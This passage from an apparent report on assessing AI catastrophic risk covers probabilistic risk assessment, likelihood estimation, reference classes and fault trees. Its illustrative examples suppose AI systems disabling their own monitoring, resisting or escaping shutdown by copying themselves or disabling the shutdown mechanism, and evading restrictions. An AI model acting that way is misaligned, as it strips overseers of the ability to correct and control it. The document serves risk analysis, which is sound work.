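
*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to organise this work for AI. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use to trace how accidents could unfold and estimate their likelihood and severity. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for general-purpose AI and built a spreadsheet workbook for carrying it out. They favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

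**A taxonomy of aspects.** The assessor begins with the characteristics of the AI system and its surroundings, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects. There are four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or acting without supervision;
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity;
- affordances, such as access to tools and the speed at which the system operates;
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and parts of the natural world that could suffer harm.

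The taxonomy has five levels: four categories, ten groups, about 60 aspects, clusters of hazards, and individual hazards. The individual hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add those that apply to the system they are assessing. The categories may overlap because Wisakanto and colleagues would rather include a risk twice than leave it out.

The assessor examines the aspects in three ways. One is bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor holds every aspect fixed except one and asks what harm would become possible if that one reached its highest plausible level. For example, a modest improvement in planning might turn a model that gives scattered advice on an attack into one that can organise the whole attack.

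The assessor also considers harm from both a model's competence and its incompetence. In the pandemic case, a model might give an attacker correct instructions, or it might fail to recognise an outbreak while advising a health ministry. The combination can be worse than either alone, as when a system is good at carrying out plans but bad at noticing their side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, but point out that ordinary accuracy measures are better at detecting incompetence.

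Finally, the assessor looks for aspects that are dangerous together, such as knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Nobody can check every combination, because sixty aspects form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to work from threats that people already know or can imagine.

**Risk pathways.** The assessor then connects an aspect of the system to a harm in the world. A pathway has six elements, which an assessor could fill in for an AI-assisted pandemic as follows:

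1. Source aspect: the model's knowledge of biochemistry.
2. Hazard close to the source: a user applies that knowledge to making a weapon.
3. Intermediate step: a laboratory makes a DNA sequence from the model's specifications without a safety review.
4. Propagation operator, meaning the way the risk spreads or grows between steps: targeted misuse.
5. Hazard close to the harm: the pathogen gets out of containment.
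6. Terminal aspect: people's health.

Assessors trace pathways forward from the model's knowledge, asking what someone could do with it, and backward from an outbreak, asking what must have happened just before. The backward search may identify a laboratory with poor safety reviews, which would be dangerous whichever model it used, or if it used none. Fault trees and event trees can organise these searches, although Koessler and Schuett doubt that linear chains of yes-or-no events can represent AI catastrophes well.

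The paper lists 26 propagation operators. Some describe technical problems, such as a malfunction or a mismatch between a system's goals and those of its users. Others describe social processes, such as small harms accumulating or many systems making the same mistake. An assessor can apply a different operator to a familiar pathway and see whether a new risk results.

**Bands for severity and likelihood.** For each scenario, the assessor chooses one of six severity levels. The levels cover several kinds of harm, including economic and environmental damage, but the thresholds for deaths are the easiest to compare:

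| Severity level | Name | Minimum deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 |
| 3 | Severe | 700 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million |

The thresholds above level 1 come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, and rounding the results. The first three are 20 (from 21), 700 (from 21 × 34 = 714) and 40,000 (from 714 × 55 = 39,270). Each band is wider than the one below it, which suits harms that can spread through a whole society. But the top band includes both 500 million deaths and the extinction of all 8 billion people, so an assessor who cares about the difference has to record it separately.

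There are nine likelihood levels. Levels 8 to 1 each cover a factor of ten, from a chance of at least 1 in 10 (level 8) down to a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million (level 1). Level 0 covers chances below 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion has no level. The likelihood is the chance of an outcome of the chosen severity within a stated period, such as one or five years. For example, a 1 in 2,000 chance over five years of a pandemic that kills 10 million people would be severity 5 and likelihood 5. The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a level of risk from 0 to 9.

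Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands because exact probabilities would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. They require assessors to record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result depends on them. Team members make separate estimates, discuss any large differences, and then report the highest estimate that someone can justify.

It is still unclear whether this procedure finds more risks than a good workshop. The 2025 paper described an early version of the workbook that users were only beginning to test. Experts who reviewed drafts liked the two-way tracing and the attention to both competence and incompetence, but their approval doesn't show that the procedure works better than other methods. Ziosi and colleagues also cite the framework as a promising adaptation, though two of its creators are among their co-authors. In a comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto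 and colleagues gave probabilistic risk assessment the top rating on seven of nine measures and the lowest on enforcing objectivity. They also acknowledge that a prepared list of categories and examples can make assessors less likely to imagine risks outside it.

### Why a list tends to understate the total

A longer taxonomy cannot remove the basic difficulty, which is that nobody can list every way in which a catastrophe might happen. The probability of a catastrophe has two parts:

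P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by at least one listed route) + P(catastrophe only by unlisted routes)

A total that includes only the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the true likelihood, because unlisted scenarios cannot contribute a negative amount. For example, if an assessor correctly calculates that the listed routes to an AI-assisted pandemic have a combined likelihood of 0.5% over ten years, the true total must be at least 0.5%. It would be 0.6% if the unlisted routes added 0.1%, and 2.5% if they added 2%.

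The argument that omissions make a total too low assumes that the listed risks have been assessed correctly. If the assessor has exaggerated them, the published total may be too high despite the omissions. Double counting can have the same effect. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only through the theft of a model, which has a likelihood of 1%, and that the register lists this risk under both "security" and "misuse". Adding the two entries gives 2%, twice the real figure. Omissions are therefore a reason to expect a total to be too low, but they do not prove that any particular published total is.

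Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level of risk in each group of aspects to avoid adding up the risks of overlapping scenarios. This prevents a serious risk from being averaged out, but it can understate the combined risk from many smaller ones. If there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a 0.1% likelihood, the highest likelihood is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. This understatement would remain even if the list of scenarios were complete.

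Omissions probably matter less for the AI-assisted pandemic than for loss of control. Every route to the pandemic requires someone to obtain a pathogen and the pathogen to get out. An assessor can study those steps and put controls there without knowing every way a model might have helped. Loss of control has no physical step that every route must include. Even the four entries in the register above include both a system that resists shutdown and one that nobody tries to shut down.

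### Ways to deal with the missing scenarios

The simplest response is to add an entry called "any other route" with its own likelihood. If the listed routes total 0.5% and the assessor puts 0.3% on everything else, the overall likelihood is 0.8%. Leaving the entry out treats its likelihood as zero, which is hard to defend. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise recommend an "ample buffer" for risks nobody has foreseen.

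An assessor has almost nothing on which to base the number in a catch-all entry, and the entry gives a developer no specific control to build. But the assessor can use the register's history to check whether earlier numbers were reasonable. Suppose the assessor discovers a new route with a likelihood of 0.2%. If nothing else has changed, that 0.2% should come out of the catch-all, reducing it from 0.3% to 0.1% and leaving the total at 0.8%. If the assessor instead keeps the catch-all at 0.3% every time someone finds a new route, the total will keep rising, which suggests that the original allowance was too small.

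Another approach is to have two teams identify risks separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many risks both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If each team finds 20 scenarios and 10 are on both lists, each team has found half of the other's scenarios. If each has also found about half of all scenarios, the total is about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 are missing.

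This calculation fails if some scenarios are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 40 scenarios, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Both teams find all the obvious ones, and each also finds two obscure ones that the other misses. Each list then has 22 entries, with 20 in common. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 20, or about 24, which is the number the teams have already found between them. They would conclude that their search was complete when 16 scenarios were still missing.

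AI safety researchers who have read the same papers would probably produce similar lists, so a second team is more useful if it includes people with different knowledge, such as a hospital manager, a bank regulator or someone who thinks the standard loss-of-control stories are implausible. For a similar reason, Koessler and Schuett advise companies to maintain at least two complementary typologies. Even then, comparing lists only estimates how many scenarios are missing, and one missing scenario could be more likely than all the others combined.

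Unlike the other methods, tracing back from harms lets an assessor divide an outcome into cases that cover every possibility. If people permanently lose control of AI systems, either they try to regain it and fail, or they never try. If they never try, either they do not notice the problem, or they notice and do not act. These cases leave no gaps because each division is between a statement and its opposite.

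Completeness is no longer guaranteed once the assessor asks why people would notice a problem and not act. They might depend on the systems, profit from them or believe the systems' reassurances, but there may be other reasons. A sensible compromise is to use divisions that cover every case for as long as possible, then add a small catch-all entry to each branch. The assessor still has to guess the numbers for these entries, but each guess is at least about something specific, such as "other reasons why people would not act".

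### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Tracing back works best when the assessor can name a decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that there may not be one. The paper contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system overpowering humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has described an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event".

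Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions could include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers usually classify these as social or ethical risks and study them separately from existential ones. Kasirzadeh argues that they may be early parts of the causal process that leads to such a collapse.

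A simple example shows why a risk register can miss this. Imagine a society with five essential systems: its banks, courts, elections, news media and electricity supply. Each year there is a 2% chance of a severe shock, such as a war. The society collapses after a shock if three or more of the systems are weak, and otherwise recovers. Suppose AI weakens all five, each in a different way.

An assessor who examines the five effects one at a time will find that none could lead to collapse on its own, so their estimated contributions to existential risk add up to zero. But when all five systems are weak, the chance of collapse is 2% per year. The assessor misses this risk, even after listing every disruption, because it comes entirely from their combination.

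An assessor can include such a risk under ISO 31000, since a change of circumstances counts as an event. The assessor could enter "three or more essential systems are too weak to withstand a severe shock" as the event, list the separate disruptions as risk sources, and track the condition of each system. Fishbone analysis is unlikely to produce this entry, since it does not show causes that reinforce each other. Causal mapping, which Koessler and Schuett also recommend, is more suitable because a group draws arrows between events and looks for clusters and feedback loops.

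Wisakanto and colleagues also account for gradual harm, through propagation operators such as accumulation and compounding. These operators are optional, and the version of the procedure they recommend for standard assessments includes interactions between aspects but omits the operators. An assessor who follows that recommendation could still notice an accumulative risk, but would not have to look for one in this way.

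Under the accumulative hypothesis, any small harm might contribute to an eventual collapse, so an assessor could add every misleading advertisement and every lost job to a register of existential risks, which would make the register useless. Some threshold is necessary. Kasirzadeh leaves its value to other work, but suggests that historical trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring could help set it. Until someone sets it, an assessor can at least require whoever adds an entry to explain which system the harm weakens and how that would make recovery from a shock less likely.

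It is also unclear who would make the entry. One developer's models might account for a small part of the false information in one country, and the final shock might be a banking crisis with no apparent connection to AI. A government would have to collect information about all five systems, not just AI models, to see the combination.

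## What a likelihood means without a record of past events

Every entry in a risk register needs a likelihood, but the meaning of "a 2% chance within ten years" is not obvious for a permanent loss of control over AI systems, which can happen only once.

### Frequency and degree of belief

People use "probability" in two senses. In the frequentist sense, it is how often something happens when the same conditions repeat many times. A die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a four because about a sixth of the throws in a long series show a four. In the Bayesian sense, it is how strongly someone believes something will happen. An assessor who puts loss of control at 2% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 2 red balls and 98 white ones.

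ISO 31000 defines likelihood broadly enough to include both frequencies and degrees of belief. The likelihood of a laboratory accident can be a frequency, but a permanent loss of control cannot repeat, so its likelihood has to be a degree of belief. Two entries in one register could therefore both read "1%" even though one is based on 10,000 observations and the other on an afternoon's discussion. The definition does not require different labels for them, but readers need to know whether each figure is a frequency or a degree of belief.

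A degree of belief still has to respond to evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, explain that Bayesian assessors must give reasons for their probabilities and revise them using Bayes' theorem. One form of the theorem is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

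Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of loss of control at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. They learn that a model disabled its own monitoring during a test, and agree that this result is three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that is not. The sceptic's probability rises to about 3% (odds of 1:99 become 3:99) and the pessimist's to about 43% (1:4 becomes 3:4). Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 14, although both applied the same rule to the same evidence. In most sciences, further evidence would soon bring the estimates together, but Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risks is so sparse that the starting probabilities have an unusually large influence.

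### What a clean record shows

People have used frontier models widely for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without a catastrophe. If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, then the chance of no catastrophe in n years is (1 − p)^n. If p were 90%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000, so an assessor could use this record to reject that value with some confidence.

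The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Four years without an event are too few to rule out a yearly risk that high, but the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

An assessor who wants an estimate instead of a bound can use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s of the past n years, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next year. With no catastrophes in four years, that probability is 1 in 6.

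| Clean years | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability | Laplace's estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 53% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 1,002 |

It would take nearly 3,000 clean years to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first year, every value of p from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. With so few years of data, that assumption determines most of the answer. The rule also takes no account of what the event is, so it gives 1 in 6 both for a disaster that kills 800 million people and for one that kills everybody. For seven disasters, no two of which can happen in the same year, the probabilities add up to 7/6, which is impossible. The rule also gives a 2 in 3 chance that almost anything that has not happened in the past four years will happen in the next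 ten. The 1 in 6 is therefore no reason for alarm about AI, although four years without a disaster are not much reassurance either.

The pandemic has a longer record, at least for the risk without AI. If an assessor found no deliberately caused pandemic in the 80 years before ChatGPT, the upper bound on that yearly risk would be 3.7%. The assessor can also extrapolate from smaller events. Beard and colleagues cite work that assumes deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. If attacks that kill at least 10 people happen once a decade, and each tenfold increase makes them three times rarer, an attack that kills at least 10 million would happen about once in 7,300 years. If the factor is four instead of three, it would happen about once in 41,000 years.

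Estimates of likelihood can differ enormously even when there is a partial record of past events. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the pandemic risk from research that alters influenza viruses. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Near misses can add information to a short record. If the chance of an asteroid of a given size hitting the Earth is 0.4% a year, a century of observations will probably contain no impacts, but it may contain several close passes. An AI developer could likewise count the times an agent got past some but not all of its restrictions. The developer would still have to judge how close each case came to a disaster, which is harder than measuring how far away an asteroid passed.

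### When the risk is changing

The upper bound and Laplace's rule both assume a constant risk, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose the yearly risk was 0.001% in the first year and grew tenfold each year, reaching 1% in the fourth. The chance of four years without an event would be about 99%, so the record would almost certainly give no warning of the 10% risk in the fifth year.

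*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) shows where this kind of reasoning works well. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If the rate has varied, the calculation still gives an upper bound on its average over the period.

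The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and undiscovered natural hazards, because our ancestors faced all of them. It does not cover AI, because 200,000 years of survival without AI systems is no evidence about whether people can survive with them.

### Survivors cannot observe their own extinction

People can only observe a history in which humans have not gone extinct, whether the yearly risk was one in a billion or one in two. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that survival therefore gives a false sense of security. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would live in a region that had escaped so far by chance.

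They looked for evidence that avoided this problem. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such disasters happen to a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. The result does not generally apply to disasters that humans cause.

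Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the problem affects their bound on the extinction rate. They assumed that humans had to pass some step, such as developing language, before anyone could study the record. In the simplest version, correcting for this no more than doubled the bound. If the extinction rate had been high, the few who reached that step would have reached it quickly and would find only a short history. The correction became large when observers needed a fixed and very long time to appear, which they considered implausible.

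Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that heads is unlikely. Thomas holds that this conclusion is the same even if heads would have killed the observer.

A commenter on a forum post about Rose (2024) worked through a numerical example. Suppose you think the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and you survive one year. The probability that the yearly chance is 50% then falls from one half to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), or about 36%. The commenter showed that the two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give this answer. Another commenter found that one of the theories gives about 39% if there are two inhabited planets instead of one.

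The dispute makes little difference to an assessment of AI. Only extinction would leave no observers, whereas a pandemic that killed 800 million people would leave about 7 billion to record it. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, the record covers only four years.

### Choosing a reference class

When an event has no direct precedent, an assessor can estimate its likelihood from the frequency in a broader group of similar events, called a reference class. The estimate depends on the class chosen. An insurer could place a driver among all drivers in the same city, or among drivers of the same age with the same car, and would get a different risk from each.

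*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) separates the question of which class gives the true probability from the question of which probability should guide a person's beliefs and decisions. Hájek answers the first by arguing that every probability is conditional. The driver has one probability given the city and another given the age and car, and there is no further "true" probability. Hájek concedes that the second question remains. An insurer can partly answer it by checking which class best predicted last year's claims, but an assessor of loss of control has no comparable record to check.

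The table gives some candidate classes. The figures for technologies and coups are illustrative. Those for vertebrates come from *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, which evaluated 29,400 species and counted about 543 species lost since 1900.

| Reference class | Frequency it suggests |
|---|---|
| 100 major technologies, none of which permanently escaped human control | About 1% for the next technology, by Laplace's rule |
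| 1,000 technologies with the same record | About 0.1% for the next technology |
| Vertebrate species, at the natural background rate of extinction | 0.02% per century |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | About 1.8% in 120 years |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago, such as Neanderthals | 100% |
| Coup attempts, if half of them succeed | 50% per attempt |
| Countries, if each has a coup attempt every 50 years and half succeed | 1% per year |

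The number of members in the technology class depends on how finely the assessor divides it, for example whether the computer counts as one technology or fifty. Almost nothing in the class can make plans, yet the ability to plan is a main reason for worrying about AI.

The species class includes competition between agents of different abilities, but extinction is a different outcome from loss of control. Chickens, for example, are in no danger of extinction but have no say in their future. An assessor who counted species under human control instead of extinct species would get a higher figure.

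Coups also resemble loss of control because people who were supposed to follow orders stop doing so. However, the 50% figure applies only if AI systems make an attempt, and much of what the assessor wants to know is whether they will. People who seize power also grow old and die, so few coups are permanent.

These figures cover different periods and different outcomes, so their average would be meaningless. An assessor can still use them to test an estimate. Someone who puts the likelihood of loss of control at one in a billion should explain why AI is so much safer than every class in the table, or, if they put it at 90%, why the long record of controllable technologies has so little bearing on AI.

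The pandemic has closer precedents. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with a nerve agent. The case shows that groups with the motive exist. The cult's anthrax programme failed for technical reasons, and a model might help another group overcome such problems. An assessor cannot derive a frequency from a single case but can use it to decide which evidence to look for.

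### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The best-known criticism of such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody can justify any particular figure for AI. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation. They identify three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound, and argue that all three fail for AI.

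Induction relies on past cases. One view places events on a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events, with human extinction from AI beyond the far end. On this view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deducing a likelihood requires a trustworthy model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how much energy would cause a global disaster. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no comparable theory exists.

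**Subjective judgement** is the only remaining basis for a likelihood, and people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters normally earn trust through their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot be used to identify who overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does so except when it is below 1%, when they say 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

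Each of these premises is open to challenge. The argument's proponents concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Their argument is also about extinction, while an assessor may be interested in much smaller harms. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is low enough for industrial accidents and past attacks to be informative. An assessor can also split an unprecedented outcome into steps, some of which have precedents.

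The demand for a tested theory may be too strict. Before switching on a new particle collider in the United States, physicists considered whether it might destroy the Earth. They had well-tested theories and knew that cosmic rays regularly cause more energetic collisions. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that published estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. With today's population of 8 billion, the highest estimate would mean 80,000 expected deaths. Even with good theory, someone had to decide which estimate to believe and whether the risk was low enough to proceed.

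The argument about track records depends on the choice of questions. In the thought experiment, only about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all the forecasts do nothing to distinguish the two forecasters. A test using only rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose 300 events each have a true probability of one in a million, and a forecaster gives each of them 1%. If those forecasts were right, about three of the events would be expected to happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 questions could expose the error. This does not show that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods is also good at forecasting AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on that point.

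More generally, any decision about a risk implies some view of its likelihood. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The rule is worth its cost if the likelihood of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the likelihood were lower, even if it never writes down a number.

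This reply is correct but limited. The decision implies only that the likelihood is below 1 in 10,000, and a government could reject the rule for other reasons, such as a principle about freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

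One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Appealing to the burden of proof does not answer this, because the burden of proof is a political principle about who must justify themselves. People who face a risk they never agreed to could argue that the burden lies with the developers.

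Another reader pointed out that a probability depends on what people do about the risk. If humanity would certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact is almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. Under ISO 31000, an assessor can address this by stating which controls they assumed when estimating a likelihood.

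Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a legislator who cites a survey average to justify a law. It is much weaker against a developer's risk assessment, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

### Deep uncertainty and ranges of probability

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins apply the term to human extinction because its possible causes are either historically very improbable or unprecedented. In an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke reports that risk scholars generally treat some uncertainty as too extreme to quantify in practice. Cooke also criticises people who adopt a published table of existential risk probabilities without considering how the catastrophes would happen.

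An assessor who cannot justify one precise number can still give a range, or a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose the assessor can defend any likelihood from 0.1% to 10% for the $10 trillion catastrophe, but cannot narrow the range further. The table lists three measures, each of which would completely prevent the catastrophe.

| Cost of the measure | Worth its cost if the likelihood is above | Result for the range 0.1% to 10% |
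|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Worth it everywhere in the range |
| $300 billion | 3% | Depends on the likelihood |
| $2 trillion | 20% | Not worth it anywhere in the range |

The range is enough to decide two of the three cases. For the third, the $300 billion measure, the range shows that the evidence cannot settle the matter. A single number would hide this, and the decision would depend on which average the assessor chose. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which favours the measure. The geometric mean, the midpoint if each tenfold step counts equally, is 1%, which counts against it.

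Another method, evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities, records how much of an assessor's belief the evidence leaves uncommitted. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) evaluate it in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about human adaptability might support a 30% probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it does not. One interpretation is that the remaining 60% could belong to either side, which puts the probability of extinction between 10% and 70%. The assessor then combines this evidence with other evidence. Beard and colleagues had not found a good application of the method to existential risk.

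The ends of a range are also judgements, and an assessor who cannot defend an estimate of 1% may find it just as hard to defend 0.1% as a minimum. A range from 0% to 100% cannot be wrong, but it is useless, and Bayes' theorem cannot narrow it because a starting probability of 0% or 100% stays the same whatever the evidence. A wide range also lets developers and campaigners quote whichever end supports their case.

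The ISO process can solve the last problem, because the organisation sets its criteria before the assessment and can decide then which end of the range has to meet them. If even the top of the range must be below the limit, a developer has a reason to collect evidence that would narrow the range, whereas a developer that only needs the bottom to be below the limit benefits from not collecting it.

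### Comparing the available methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantified an existential hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They then informally rated ten methods on a four-point scale from very low to high, using criteria that included rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence) and accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it).

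| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which link causes by conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
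| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts, such as the Delphi technique | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The analytical arguments include the doomsday argument, which needs no evidence about any particular hazard. If our place in history is not special, there is a 97.5% chance that we are not living in the last 2.5% of it. For a species 200,000 years old, that means a 97.5% chance of surviving at least another 5,100 years. Another version gave a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues rated such arguments poorly but thought they could help people choose a starting probability before looking at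 the evidence.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review in the same year. He summarises three points in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. The first is that most of the surveyed studies had not quantified existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues defined it, because they had estimated only the probability of an event. The probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that an event happens and that its harm exceeds some threshold. For example, if the chance of an engineered outbreak is 2%, and the chance that such an outbreak kills 800 million people is 1 in 200, the chance of a catastrophe of that size is 1 in 10,000.

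Baum also noticed that the methods rated well for quality were rated poorly for accessibility, and concluded that there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". Baum argued that quantifying a risk is worth the effort only if the number could change a decision. People should adopt a measure that reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

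In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but maintained that researchers could easily improve on both. According to their original review, for example, people can learn to judge their own uncertainty more accurately in a few hours, and writing down assumptions takes almost no effort, yet researchers had done neither in many of the studies.

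The ratings apply differently to the two AI catastrophes. For a pandemic, a well-funded team could use the method rated highest for quality, adapting an existing model of how diseases spread, although it would still need to estimate the chance of a release. Nobody has an equivalent model of how people lose control of AI systems, and there is no series of smaller losses to extrapolate from. The best-rated methods left for that risk are Bayesian networks and structured questioning of experts, which both depend on human judgement for most of their numbers.

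## Calculating a likelihood from a chain of events

In decomposition, an assessor splits an outcome into steps, estimates the likelihood of each step and combines the estimates. The method is useful when nobody can count how often the outcome itself has happened, as with people permanently losing control of AI systems. The assessor can still measure how often a filter fails, how often monitoring misses a forbidden action and how long staff take to answer an alarm.

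The approach comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the likelihood of severe reactor accidents. The analysts had no such accidents to count, but they could study failures of the parts that would have to fail first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

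They add that the method fits AI less well because nobody can list in advance all the ways a language model might fail, and because some failures hide the error.

### Four ways to set out a chain

A fault tree starts with the outcome and works back to its causes through logical "gates". At an AND gate, every cause has to happen. At an OR gate, one is enough. If the causes are independent, the formulas are:

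AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an AI system can keep running after a shutdown order in two ways. In the first, it gets internet access (10%) and copies itself without anyone noticing (5%). In the second, it disables the shutdown mechanism (1%). The first way needs both events, so its likelihood is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The likelihood of at least one of the two is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5%. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome. Disabling the shutdown mechanism is a minimal cut set by itself, so the developer should probably look at it first.

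An event tree starts from an initial event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. The frequency of each final outcome is the frequency of the initial event multiplied by the probabilities along its branch. Suppose someone begins a biological attack with a model's help once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The attacker has a 5% chance of making a working pathogen, then a 50% chance of releasing it before the police intervene, and the release has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic. The frequency of a pandemic by this route is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. A release that health authorities contain is nine times as frequent. Halving any of the four numbers halves the frequency of a pandemic, so a government can look for the one that is cheapest to halve.

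A bow tie joins the two diagrams at a central event, with barriers between each threat and the event:

frequency of the event = the sum, over all threats, of (frequency of the threat × chance that every barrier in its path fails)

If thieves try to steal a model once a year and have to defeat two independent barriers that fail 10% and 20% of the time, they succeed 0.02 times a year on average. If a control that makes stolen copies useless then fails 25% of the time, a usable theft happens 0.005 times a year.

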